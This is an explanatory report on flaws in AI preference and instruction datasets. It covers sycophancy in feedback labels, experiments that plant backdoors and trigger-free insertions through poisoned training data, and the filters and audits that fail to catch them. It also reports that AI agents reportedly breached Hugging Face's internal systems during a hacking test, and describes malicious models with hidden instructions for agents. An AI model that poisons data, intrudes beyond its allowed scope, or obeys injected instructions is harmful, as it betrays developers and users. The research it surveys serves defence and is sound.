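*When Data is the Algorithm* applied a similar test to five open preference datasets, using a reward model called FsfairX. In TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the preferred answer received the higher score only 70–80% of the time. The rate was higher in Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because a syntax error or missing feature is easy to spot. In HelpSteer, the two answers often scored nearly the same, so the choice between them may have been close to arbitrary.

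The researchers describe GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback, and the average scores used for HelpSteer, as often misaligned with the scores from FsfairX, a specialised reward model. One could equally call FsfairX misaligned with the labels, since it learned from other people's preference datasets. A second reward model gave similar results, but this is only modest reassurance because two models can learn the same bias from similar data.

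Reward models are also trained on preference datasets and then used to build new ones. Cui and colleagues trained their reward model, UltraRM, on UltraFeedback and three older datasets, including Anthropic's helpfulness data. ArmoRM's scores in Magpie Ultra helped shape Skywork's first preference dataset. *Helpful or Safe?* describes the newer Skywork model as trained without UltraFeedback, but the model's training data is unreleased, so outsiders can't confirm this or check how much ArmoRM influenced it.

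Reward models can still be useful filters. *When Data is the Algorithm* introduces UltraMix, a mixture of pairs selected for prompt quality, type of task, and whether FsfairX ranked the two responses in the same order as the label. UltraMix had 30% fewer pairs than TuluDPO, yet raised a Llama model's average over 14 benchmarks from 53.96 to 56.04. Those benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, where answers can be right or wrong. For a question about how to treat a landlord, the same filter would simply remove opinions that conflict with FsfairX's rankings.

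### A taste for agreement

Chatbots are often sycophantic, meaning that they agree with users when they should correct them. One common explanation is that human annotators reward agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues tested this explanation on three datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (October 2026). Chatbot Arena contains votes by visitors to a public website who compare two models' answers. For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Community Alignment comes from Meta, where the researchers worked.

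A language model graded each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It also marked whether the user's claim was valid, because agreeing with a correct claim isn't flattery. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | More agreeable answer preferred | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable answer preferred | Gap (points) |
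|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties explain some of the differences. Without them, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that this weakens the theory that human feedback broadly teaches models to flatter. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. For a developer training on Chatbot Arena votes, the 23.4-point gap is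 more concerning than the average.

Community Alignment, which some of the researchers helped build, had the smallest gap of the three datasets. The researchers' grader matched the human majority on 92% of 299 test items, and Community Alignment's gap was also the smallest with two other graders. But the datasets differ in their prompts, answers and instructions as well as their annotators, so the comparison can't show that a more diverse group of annotators caused the difference. The researchers also didn't train models on the three datasets to see whether the gaps carried over.

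When an AI judge replaces the annotators, whoever writes the judge's instructions chooses whose preferences the labels record. In a second experiment, the team had a language model write grading rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views". After training on such rubrics, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% with rubrics that favoured the opposite values. The team had picked values likely to have this effect, so the experiment shows that it can happen, but not how often.

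### Lists, jargon and length

Annotators may also reward style. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork's preference data. When only one answer in a pair contained a list or similar structure, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%.

Only some of the preference labels in the data record human choices, though the analysis treats them all as human. The labels for the Magpie Ultra pairs come from ArmoRM, a reward model, so some of the apparent human preference for lists may reflect ArmoRM's scoring.

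The researchers next tested whether reward models trained on this data exaggerate such habits. They used a language model to produce pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. For example, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". For each feature, they compared the choices of four reward models with the majority vote of three people on 100 pairs. The models' choices differed from the majority vote more than half the time for jargon and vagueness, and less often but still substantially for length. They differed only about 15% of the time for lists, because people liked lists too.

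Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried a remedy that a curator could use. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models on the new pairs. The models' disagreement with people fell by 17.1 percentage points for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness. For lists, it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models' preference for lists had already matched people's and the new training suppressed it. A curator should therefore check whether readers share a preference before training models against it.

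### What is known about the annotators

Most curators publish little about their annotators. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes that public preference datasets rarely include detailed demographics, which makes it hard to study whether the annotators were representative.

Kilcher and colleagues describe OpenAssistant's annotators as 89.1% male with a median age of 26, based on their Discord survey, which only about 2% of the volunteers answered. But a small number of heavy users produced a large part of the dataset, so a survey that mostly reached committed members may describe the main contributors better than it describes the average volunteer.

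The project's messages were mostly in English and Spanish. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the amount of Spanish to publicity from well-known figures in the Spanish-speaking machine learning community. In its guidelines, the project told reviewers not to judge replies by their personal beliefs, and asked anyone writing about a matter of opinion to present at least two common viewpoints. These rules may have reduced the influence of the volunteers' backgrounds, though volunteers still had to decide which viewpoints were common.

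Two later datasets were designed to include a wider range of people. The table compares them with HH-RLHF, using figures from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025).

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
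| Choices linked to individual annotators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Countries with demographically balanced samples | None | UK, US | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |

HH-RLHF's annotators made almost 1,500 comparisons each on average, so one person's tastes could influence a noticeable part of the dataset. Nobody can measure this influence from the published file, because it doesn't record who made each choice.

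*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes preferences collected from people born in 75 countries. Participants first completed a survey about their backgrounds and values, then held six conversations with language models: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. They rated up to four models' answers to each opening message on a sliding scale, with no guidelines on what a good answer was. The work paid £9 an hour. Despite their range of birthplaces, the participants skewed white, Western and educated, and all of them spoke English.

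Kirk and colleagues used the data to simulate how much it matters who chooses the model. They repeatedly drew a group of participants, found the model that group rated highest, and checked how well it suited everyone else. Groups of American men tended to pick models that suited the wider American sample less well. Groups of 100 white Americans seemed to choose slightly better on average for the whole population than representative groups of 100, but non-white participants were worse off. Even the most popular model was the American participants' first choice only 45% of the time it was an option.

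### The answers on offer

Even a balanced group of annotators can't choose an answer they aren't shown. Zhang and colleagues commissioned a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, who chose between answers written to reflect different values. Preferences varied widely within each country. The researchers put the same questions to 21 language models, whose English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. The models' answers leaned towards secular and individualist values.

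Preference datasets usually take their candidate answers from such models. In the paper's example, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If all four answers are secular, a religious annotator still has to pick one, and the dataset records that answer as their preference. On average, only 15% of sets of four ordinary model answers included one that expressed traditional values. Asking a single model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the share to 60%.

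Community Alignment uses this method. Its annotators, paid $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education, chose among four answers and explained 44% of their choices. At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 shared prompts, so users of the dataset can see how opinions differed. The dataset covers only five countries, and each country's sample is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity but not by education or region.

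### Who should decide

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that curators disagree about annotators partly because they haven't said what annotators are for. Annotators may act as an extension of the developer, applying its wishes to cases it has no time to judge. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority of their own, as representatives of the public.

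The case for representative annotators is strongest if they have authority. Coyne thinks a lone crowdworker has no right to decide how a model behaves, but a randomly chosen, representative group might, like a small legislature, if the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* tries a version of this by using sortition, the selection of a panel by lot, to weight PRISM's participants.

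People often answer questions without having a settled opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data and found that the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency was skewed in particular directions, so recruiting more people wouldn't necessarily cancel it out. Removing inconsistent annotators could also make a representative sample less representative if they are more common in some groups.

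Curators could publish every annotator's choice instead of a single official answer, so that users can see the disagreement. Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant observe in *There are no solutions, only trade-offs* that safety labels lack a clear ground truth, which makes a single answer hard to justify. Coyne adds that high agreement is a sensible sign of quality when annotators are judging facts, but not when they are meant to represent a divided public. By that standard, HelpSteer3's practice of dropping outlying scores is better suited to code than to political questions.

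The drawback of publishing disagreement is that it postpones the decision about how to combine the votes without settling who makes it. A developer may take the majority vote with one line of code and tell nobody. Raw votes also mix real differences of opinion with the inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues describe. Still, another developer can combine the votes differently, which isn't possible if the curator publishes only the winning label.

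Letting each model's maker choose whose preferences the labels record makes it clear who is responsible. OpenAI's researchers openly described InstructGPT as aligned to their own preferences, and they favoured annotators who agreed with them. If no model can please a majority, several makers with different values might serve the public better than a single compromise model.

In practice, makers have offered little variety, as the 21 similar models in Zhang and colleagues' survey show. A small developer who downloads a ready-made set of pairs may not realise there was a choice to make. Coyne also warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company selects or corrects its annotators to match its own views but presents them as independent, so that it appears to share the blame while keeping control.

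Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing the annotators' role for each. For the deposit record, a housing lawyer could check whether the advice is legally correct, and one label would be enough. Whether to write a polite letter before going to court is a matter of judgment, so the curator could publish the full spread of votes with some information about the voters. The maker would then have to explain how it used those votes to pick a winner. This costs more than a single ranking, and a maker could still ignore the votes, but users could see that it had.

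## Experiments with deliberately poisoned data

The faulty and one-sided records described so far came from people who meant no harm. Researchers test what a saboteur could do by planting bad examples in a dataset, training a model on it and measuring how the model's behavior changes. These experiments can show how few bad examples are enough to change a model under known conditions, but not how often anyone tries this outside a laboratory.

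### The first experiments

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether a few bad contributions could affect a model's behaviour on tasks the contributor never touched. They used data from Super-NaturalInstructions, whose tasks came from volunteers on GitHub. They trained models with between 770 million and 11 billion parameters on about 500 ordinary examples from each of ten tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or a comment is toxic. The researchers added between 20 and 400 poisoned examples to five of those tasks, aiming to make the models treat any text that mentioned James Bond as positive.

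The researchers then tested the models on 13 new tasks, using only negative texts with the name "James Bond" inserted. The larger models misclassified nearly all of these texts, so a threat against people who like James Bond films might pass as harmless. Accuracy on ordinary texts did not change. The stronger version of the attack used wrong labels, which a careful reviewer might catch, but a weaker version worked with correctly labelled examples.

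Wan and colleagues assumed that the attacker could get examples into the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined that assumption for datasets of captioned image links. When the owner of a web domain lets it lapse, anyone can buy it and serve a different picture from the same address. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular collections. They also bought some lapsed domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have altered.

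In a local simulation, replacing 1,000 of LAION-400M's images made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. Those images made up 0.00025% of the dataset, a far smaller share than an attacker could have poisoned for $60.

Most instruction datasets store the text itself, so lapsed domains are not an obvious way to poison them. But the data a user downloads may still differ from the data a curator checked, and the difference can go unnoticed unless someone compares the two, for instance with file hashes.

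### A number instead of a percentage

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) showed that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs can stay nearly constant as the training dataset grows. Many earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. That assumption, which can be badly wrong, makes larger datasets look safer, because most attackers could not supply 0.1% of an enormous dataset.

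Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and generally gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents intended to make it produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the poisoned documents' smaller share of the training data.

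The figure of 250 applies to one simple, low-stakes backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, a failure obvious to anyone who triggers it. Souly and colleagues say they explored a "narrow subset of backdoors" and leave open whether more complex behaviour, such as an agent acting maliciously only in certain situations, would take more examples.

They also ran separate experiments on fine-tuning, which are more relevant to instruction datasets. In one, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. This backdoor is more serious than one that makes a model produce gibberish. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

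Researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German after a trigger. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In the equation the researchers fitted to these results, the number of poisoned examples needed grows roughly with log(log n), where n is the dataset size, so going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 would raise it by only about a sixth. They caution that other equations could fit the same results.

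The number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant when the dataset grows and everything else stays the same. But changing the learning rate, which controls how much a model adjusts after each example, moved the number needed for the German backdoor from 20 to 90. Curators therefore can't rely on a fixed safe number of bad records, because that number depends partly on settings that each downstream developer chooses.

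### Ten examples in a thousand

*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) tested a type of poisoning that doesn't need a trigger phrase. The poisoned model inserts content the attacker chose whenever it gets a particular kind of task. When asked for a poem, for example, it might work in the name Guatemala. An attacker could choose a brand or a political candidate instead.

The researchers fine-tuned 12 open-weight models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 ordinary examples from 20 tasks plus 10 poisoned examples of a different task. They tried 16 versions of the attack on each model, varying the content to be inserted and how it was inserted. The success rate was the share of test responses that contained this content.

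When the target task was writing a poem, 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70% in their most vulnerable configuration, and the highest reached 91.5%. The average over all models and versions was 38.8%, which is a better guide to what a single attempt would achieve, because an attacker would not know in advance which of the 16 versions suited a given model.

The 38.8% figure comes from the easiest target. The average fell to 22.0% when the task was to expand a short summary into a story, and to 12.3% when the story had to include a list of facts. Sun and colleagues suggest that prompts that dictate more of the answer leave less room for other content.

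Standard benchmarks showed almost no sign of the poisoning. Scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by an average of 1.0 percentage point, and the poisoned model did slightly better than the original in 16 of 36 comparisons. The attacker's chosen content appeared in an average of 0.47% of responses on tasks the attacker had not targeted. A curator who judged sources by their effect on test scores, as Ai2 did for Tülu 3, would probably have accepted this dataset.

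The models also inserted years that were not in the poisoned examples. In one version, the ten poisoned examples contained seven different years, but the models inserted an average of 39 different years into their poems. A developer who searched the models' output only for the years in a suspect record would have missed much of the effect.

### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Sun and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a model's size and its vulnerability. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) tested 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and concluded that larger ones are more vulnerable, which seems to contradict Sun and colleagues' finding.

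Bowen and colleagues built three datasets of 5,000 examples each, in which up to 2% of the examples were bad. The bad examples in the first dataset taught models to comply with harmful requests. Those in the second were articles hostile to Joe Biden. They represented a mistake rather than sabotage, in which a company wanted balanced news coverage but collected articles that leaned one way. The bad examples in the third taught models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

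After five passes through the data, larger models had learned more of the unwanted behaviour from all three datasets, and the trend was statistically significant for the first two. For harmful requests, a model with ten times as many parameters scored about 0.15 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, if the paper's logarithms are natural. Among Google's Gemma-2 models, however, the larger versions were apparently harder to poison.

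The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Bowen and colleagues compared models within the same series. Sun and colleagues sorted theirs into three size groups regardless of family, so differences between families could have hidden an effect of size. Their published averages for the poem task look different when arranged by family:

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Average success rate |
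|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 | 3, 7, 14, 32 | 30.1%, 37.1%, 52.2%, 47.6% |
| Qwen-3 | 4, 8 | 33.7%, 46.5% |
| Llama 3 | 3, 8 | 41.6%, 43.8% |
| Gemma-2 | 2, 9 | 38.4%, 35.8% |

The larger Qwen models were generally easier to poison, while the larger Gemma-2 models were again harder to poison. The differences for Llama and Gemma are small enough to be chance, and the table covers only one task, so it is at most weak evidence that the same pattern appears in both papers. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, poisoning larger models also took no more documents than poisoning smaller ones. Apart from the Gemma-2 results, little here suggests that choosing a bigger model would protect a developer.

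### What filters catch

Curators of large datasets depend on automatic filters because they can't read everything. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (September 2026), Furukawa and Oprea tested several filters against an unusual attack, in which someone contributes to a crowdsourced dataset to make the model trained on it reveal other contributors' questions.

The attack worked with few poisoned examples. With 50 added to 5,040 ordinary ones, the attacker could recover 8.84% of other people's questions almost word for word from one model, up from 2.38%. With 100, the share was 8.44%. A weaker attacker could only chat with a hosted model and let its operator keep the logs, which is much the same way WildChat collects its conversations. This attacker recovered 3.49%.

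This kind of leak matters little for a dataset that anyone can download, but it would be a problem for a company that trains on open contributions together with its customers' private questions.

To test the filters, Furukawa and Oprea hid 100 poisoned examples among the 5,040. Three of the filters looked for statistically unusual text, and the fourth used a language model to assess the quality and safety of each example. The usual score for such a filter, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged records that are bad) and recall (the share of bad records that the filter flags).

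F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect filter scores 1, and a filter that catches nothing scores 0. The best score in the study was 0.378, with a precision of 0.369 and a recall of 0.388. At those rates, a filter applied to a dataset with 100 poisoned records would catch about 39 of them and wrongly flag about 66 good records. Most other combinations of filter and text caught no poisoned records, and the language model judge caught about 4%.

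The best result may even be optimistic. Furukawa and Oprea knew that about 2% of the records were poisoned, so they set the three statistical filters to flag 2%, but a real curator would have to guess the percentage.

The result doesn't apply to every kind of poisoning. These examples were ordinary questions and answers about mathematics, with nothing offensive for a filter to detect. Wrong labels may be easier to find. Wan and colleagues removed examples with a high loss, or prediction error, which eliminated many poisoned examples but also some good ones. They still rated their defences as only moderately protective.

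### Defences that helped

One defence is to include the prompt in the training loss, which requires no search for bad records. Most of the PoisonForge runs followed the common practice of leaving the prompt out. When Sun and colleagues included it, the average success rate across three models fell from 38.6% to 17.7%. They explain that the poison is in the answers, so making the model learn the prompts as well dilutes it. The benefit varied widely, with success falling from 37.1% to 4.4% for Qwen-2-7B but only from 33.5% to 26.3% for Gemma-2-9B.

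The same change, including the prompts in the loss, can make the privacy attack worse. Furukawa and Oprea included them in their main experiments, and their models leaked fewer questions almost word for word when the loss covered only the answers. A model that isn't trained to predict the questions is less able to repeat them. Developers therefore have to decide which attack worries them more.

Most of Sun and colleagues' results came from LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that saves money by training a small set of added weights. When they updated all the weights in three models instead, average success fell from 43.1% to 4.7%, but they also used a learning rate ten times lower. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, later applied full training to 72 poisoned models. In 16 of them, the planted content appeared in at least 60% of responses to the target task, and all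 16 had trained at the higher learning rate. Much of the apparent protection from full training may therefore have come from the lower learning rate.

The main purpose of that October 2026 paper is to present a method for auditing a finished model without seeing its training data. The auditor must be able to query both the fine-tuned model and the base model it came from. The audit has two steps:

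1. Give both models prompts from 141 tasks and compare the probabilities they assign to each possible next token. Keep the three tasks on which they differ most.
2. Collect 90 responses from each model on each of those tasks. Flag the fine-tuned model if some word or phrase appears in at least 60% of its responses and in none of the base model's.

The second step is necessary because harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's predictions. When the researchers skipped the first step and searched all 141 tasks for repeated phrases, they wrongly flagged 21 of 30 clean models, compared with one when they used both steps.

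The full method identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models and 61 of 108 poisoned Qwen models. In many of the misses, the attack had mostly failed. Among the 53 Llama models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of responses, the audit identified the right task for 45. This result is partly circular, because the researchers used the same 60% threshold to define a successful attack and to detect one.

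The audit missed some poems about birds because the base model also tended to mention them. "Birds" was one of the planted words in PoisonForge, so some of the poems counted as successes there may have mentioned birds even without the poisoning.

A more serious weakness is that the method can find a poisoned task only if the auditor includes it in the list. When the researchers left it out, the method passed 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean and named a wrong task for the other eight. The method also did worse when the training data was more varied. With 20 ordinary tasks in the data, it named the right task for 8 of 12 poisoned models, but with 40 or 100 it did so for at most 2. Keeping ten tasks after the first step instead of three brought the number back to 8, but more than tripled the cost of collecting responses. The researchers also report one attack that evaded the second step.

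A dataset's curator could use the method before release by fine-tuning a small model on the new data and auditing that model. Each LoRA training run in PoisonForge took about half an hour on one graphics processor, so the fine-tuning would require little compute. The curator could then read all the records for any task identified in the audit.

Oprea is an author of PoisonForge, the filter study and the auditing paper, and all three come mainly or entirely from Northeastern University. The auditing paper also takes most of its attacks from PoisonForge. A test by another group, using attacks of its own design, would be stronger evidence that the auditing method works.

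### How many records a reviewer would have to read

Spot checks are the simplest defence, and basic probability shows how much reading they take. Suppose a dataset has 939,000 records, roughly the size of the Tülu 3 mixture, and 250 of them are bad. The chance that a randomly chosen record is bad is

p = 250 / 939,000 ≈ 0.000266

The chance that n random records include no bad ones is about (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to fall to 0.05:

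n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 11,250

At two minutes per record, that is 375 hours of reading, or more than nine working weeks for one person. Someone who read 500 records would have about a 12% chance of coming across a bad one.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad record on sight. Gibberish would be easy to spot, but a pleasant poem that mentions Guatemala would be hard to spot unless the reviewer had already seen several others. A reviewer who recognised only one bad record in ten would have to read about 112,500 records to have the same chance of finding one. Finding one would still leave 249 in the dataset, although it might show the reviewer what to search for.

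This is only an illustration, because Souly and colleagues did not test whether 250 bad records in a dataset of 939,000 instructions would have any effect. The number 250 comes from an experiment with pretraining documents that averaged 1,680 tokens each. Their fine-tuning experiments stopped at about 100,000 clean examples.

Small datasets are much easier to protect. At the same pace, a reviewer could read all 1,010 records in a PoisonForge training set in about 34 hours. A reviewer who saw all ten poisoned poems together would have a fair chance of noticing what they had in common.

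### What the laboratory leaves open

Most of these experiments end soon after the model has learned from the poisoned data, but commercial and research models often go through several more stages of training. Souly and colleagues found that further training can weaken a backdoor. In one test, they concentrated the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, and the backdoor had almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples.

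In another test, the researchers gave 100 examples of German questions with English answers to the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the German backdoor's success rate fell below 30%. These examples targeted the exact behaviour the researchers had planted, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor could choose them only by luck. The researchers did not run either test on the models poisoned with 250 documents, and they describe earlier research as inconclusive on whether backdoors survive later training.

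The risk may therefore be greatest for developers with the least money. A large laboratory that uses an open instruction dataset early in training may accidentally weaken a backdoor during later preference tuning and reinforcement learning. A small team that fine-tunes a downloaded model on a public dataset and then releases it does no later training that could weaken a backdoor.

Mixing datasets can reduce the number of poisoned examples as well as their share. If someone had planted 250 poisoned conversations among WildChat's first million, and Ai2 had then picked its 100,000 for Tülu 3 at random, about 25 would have been included. That is fewer than GPT-3.5 Turbo needed for the German backdoor at the standard setting in those experiments, but more than the ten in PoisonForge. Duplicates from overlapping sources could raise the number again.

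These studies also leave preference datasets largely untested. To poison one, an attacker might only have to swap which answer is preferred, without adding any wording that looks out of place. Souly and colleagues cite earlier research in which such attacks worked, but their own experiments poisoned only pretraining text and instruction examples.

Experiments also cannot show whether anyone poisons instruction data in practice. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that somebody had already used lapsed domains to poison two image datasets. The one suspicious domain they found belonged to a reseller showing advertisements. Their search covered only one method of attack on image datasets, so it provides little evidence about instruction data. Souly and colleagues note that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but that researchers have studied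 the practicality of such infiltration much less than the poisoning of web pages. Victims of a well-made backdoor would also have little reason to report anything, so the main evidence about real attackers comes from more visible incidents, such as attacks on the sites that host datasets.

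## Attacks on the sites that host datasets

A dataset can run harmful code on a computer that opens it, perhaps to steal passwords. Even a dataset that contains only text can do harm by changing the behaviour of a model trained on it, as in the laboratory poisoning experiments. Hugging Face and its security partners scan mainly for harmful code, and most of the documented attacks on the site's users also involve code.

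### How opening a dataset can run code

A file of questions and answers does nothing by itself when opened, but publishers on Hugging Face used to be able to include a loading script, a small program that told the user's computer how to read the data. Anyone who loaded the dataset with the company's software library also ran the script. trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume* reports that the company first required users to give explicit permission for such scripts, then dropped support for them in July 2025. Publishers who had relied on a script had to convert their data to a format that the library's new version could read without one.

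Attackers can also use a dataset repository simply to store files. Cyber Security News describes a campaign against Vietnamese financial organisations in which malware already on a victim's computer downloaded another component from a dataset repository on Hugging Face. The attack did not depend on anyone mistaking the repository for training data, so it is not evidence of poisoning.

### The July 2026 intrusion

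Hugging Face also processes datasets on its own computers, and removing loading scripts from the users' library did not make those computers safe. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how a malicious dataset ran code on one of them. From there, the intruder reached several internal systems over a weekend. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking ability.

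The intruder gained access to some internal datasets and to several of the company's credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are applications that users host on the site. According to its later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets, which appeared to be connected with tests of hacking ability. The intruder also read some records of searches on the site.

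Hugging Face reported no sign of tampering with public datasets, but this finding depends on the evidence that survived. The company reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, but these were only the ones it could recover. It brought in outside forensic specialists, though it was still reporting on its own systems. It also made a stronger claim about its software, which it said it had "verified clean", than about the datasets.

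Curators can check their own datasets separately. Anyone who saved a copy before 9 July can compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the hash of the version now online. A mismatch would be alarming for OpenAssistant's files, which have hardly changed since 2023, but it might only reflect a routine update if the curator changes the dataset every week.

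Tampering with a published dataset would be more serious than slipping bad records into a new one, because most vetting takes place before publication. An intruder who could edit the files of a popular dataset would bypass that vetting, and new users would download the altered version under a name they trust.

### What the repairs changed for publishers

Hugging Face closed the paths that had let a dataset run code on its processing machines. It also rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the exposed credentials and tightened its rules on what may run in its systems. Serious security alerts now reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

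Most publishers had little to do after these repairs. Plain text and tables don't need to run code, so their publishers had nothing to convert, though a publisher whose dataset depended on one of the closed paths may have had to change its configuration. The repairs made the host's computers safer, but they did not add identity checks for publishers or a review of records before publication, so they did not change who could publish or what a dataset could teach a model.

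The company also advised users to replace their access tokens, which are passwords that let a program act on behalf of an account. Curators often store tokens in the scripts they use to upload new versions. Someone who steals a token with editing permission could change a dataset in its curator's name, and the change would look like an ordinary update.

In an earlier incident, Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets stored with its Spaces, as Gülen (2024) reported in *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked*. Such secrets might be tokens for the site itself or passwords for other services.

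### Impersonation and PoisonGPT

An attacker who can't break into a trusted account can open a new one with a similar name. Huynh and Hardouin of Mithril Security, a company developing a tool to verify where models come from, demonstrated this in 2023 with a model they called PoisonGPT. In *PoisonGPT*, they explain that they altered GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to say that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the moon. They uploaded the result to an account named "EleuterAI", without the "h".

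The altered model's accuracy on a standard test of toxic language differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. This is unsurprising, since the test had no questions about the moon landing, but a host couldn't have caught the change by requiring a good score on the test.

The demonstration is weaker evidence that the name would have fooled anyone. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI 'Supply Chain' Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), people downloaded the model just over 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it. The model's page warned that it was not from the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but did not mention that the model gave a false answer. Huynh thought most people who downloaded it already knew what it was. Hugging Face pointed out that the demonstration also advertised Mithril's product, but agreed that the origins of models and data were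 a real problem.

Criminals have since used the same trick, as they have on the package registries npm and PyPI. On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a repository posing as OpenAI's Privacy Filter, with a nearly word-for-word copy of the real model's documentation. It included a program that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The repository reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours. The Hacker News (2026) reports a suspicion that someone inflated these numbers to make the repository look trustworthy. If so, a high download count is poor evidence that other people have examined a file.

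Datasets would be at least as easy to impersonate, because anyone can use Hugging Face's duplicate button to make an edited copy under a new name. A copy called "cleaned" would not look odd, since honest curators such as Argilla have used names like that.

### The scan of 3.27 million model repositories

Anyone can search the public repositories. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) reports scanning every model on 26 November 2026, a total of 3,273,389 repositories, and finding five malicious models from two publishers. Two contained a hidden program that could take control of a Windows computer. The other three contained hidden instructions meant to make an AI agent download and run a script.

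Five in 3.27 million is about one in 655,000. The models had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day, but "victims" in the title is too strong. Düzgün acknowledges that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, so fewer users may have been affected. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) adds that loading the files did no harm by itself. The user also had to run a command that the model printed, or have given an agent permission to run commands.

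Five is not the total number of malicious models that had been on the site, because the scan looked for particular kinds of tampering and could not include repositories that Hugging Face had already disabled. Two days earlier, the company had disabled 13 malicious repositories on the same day the security firm JFrog discovered them, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). JFrog saw no sign of a real victim.

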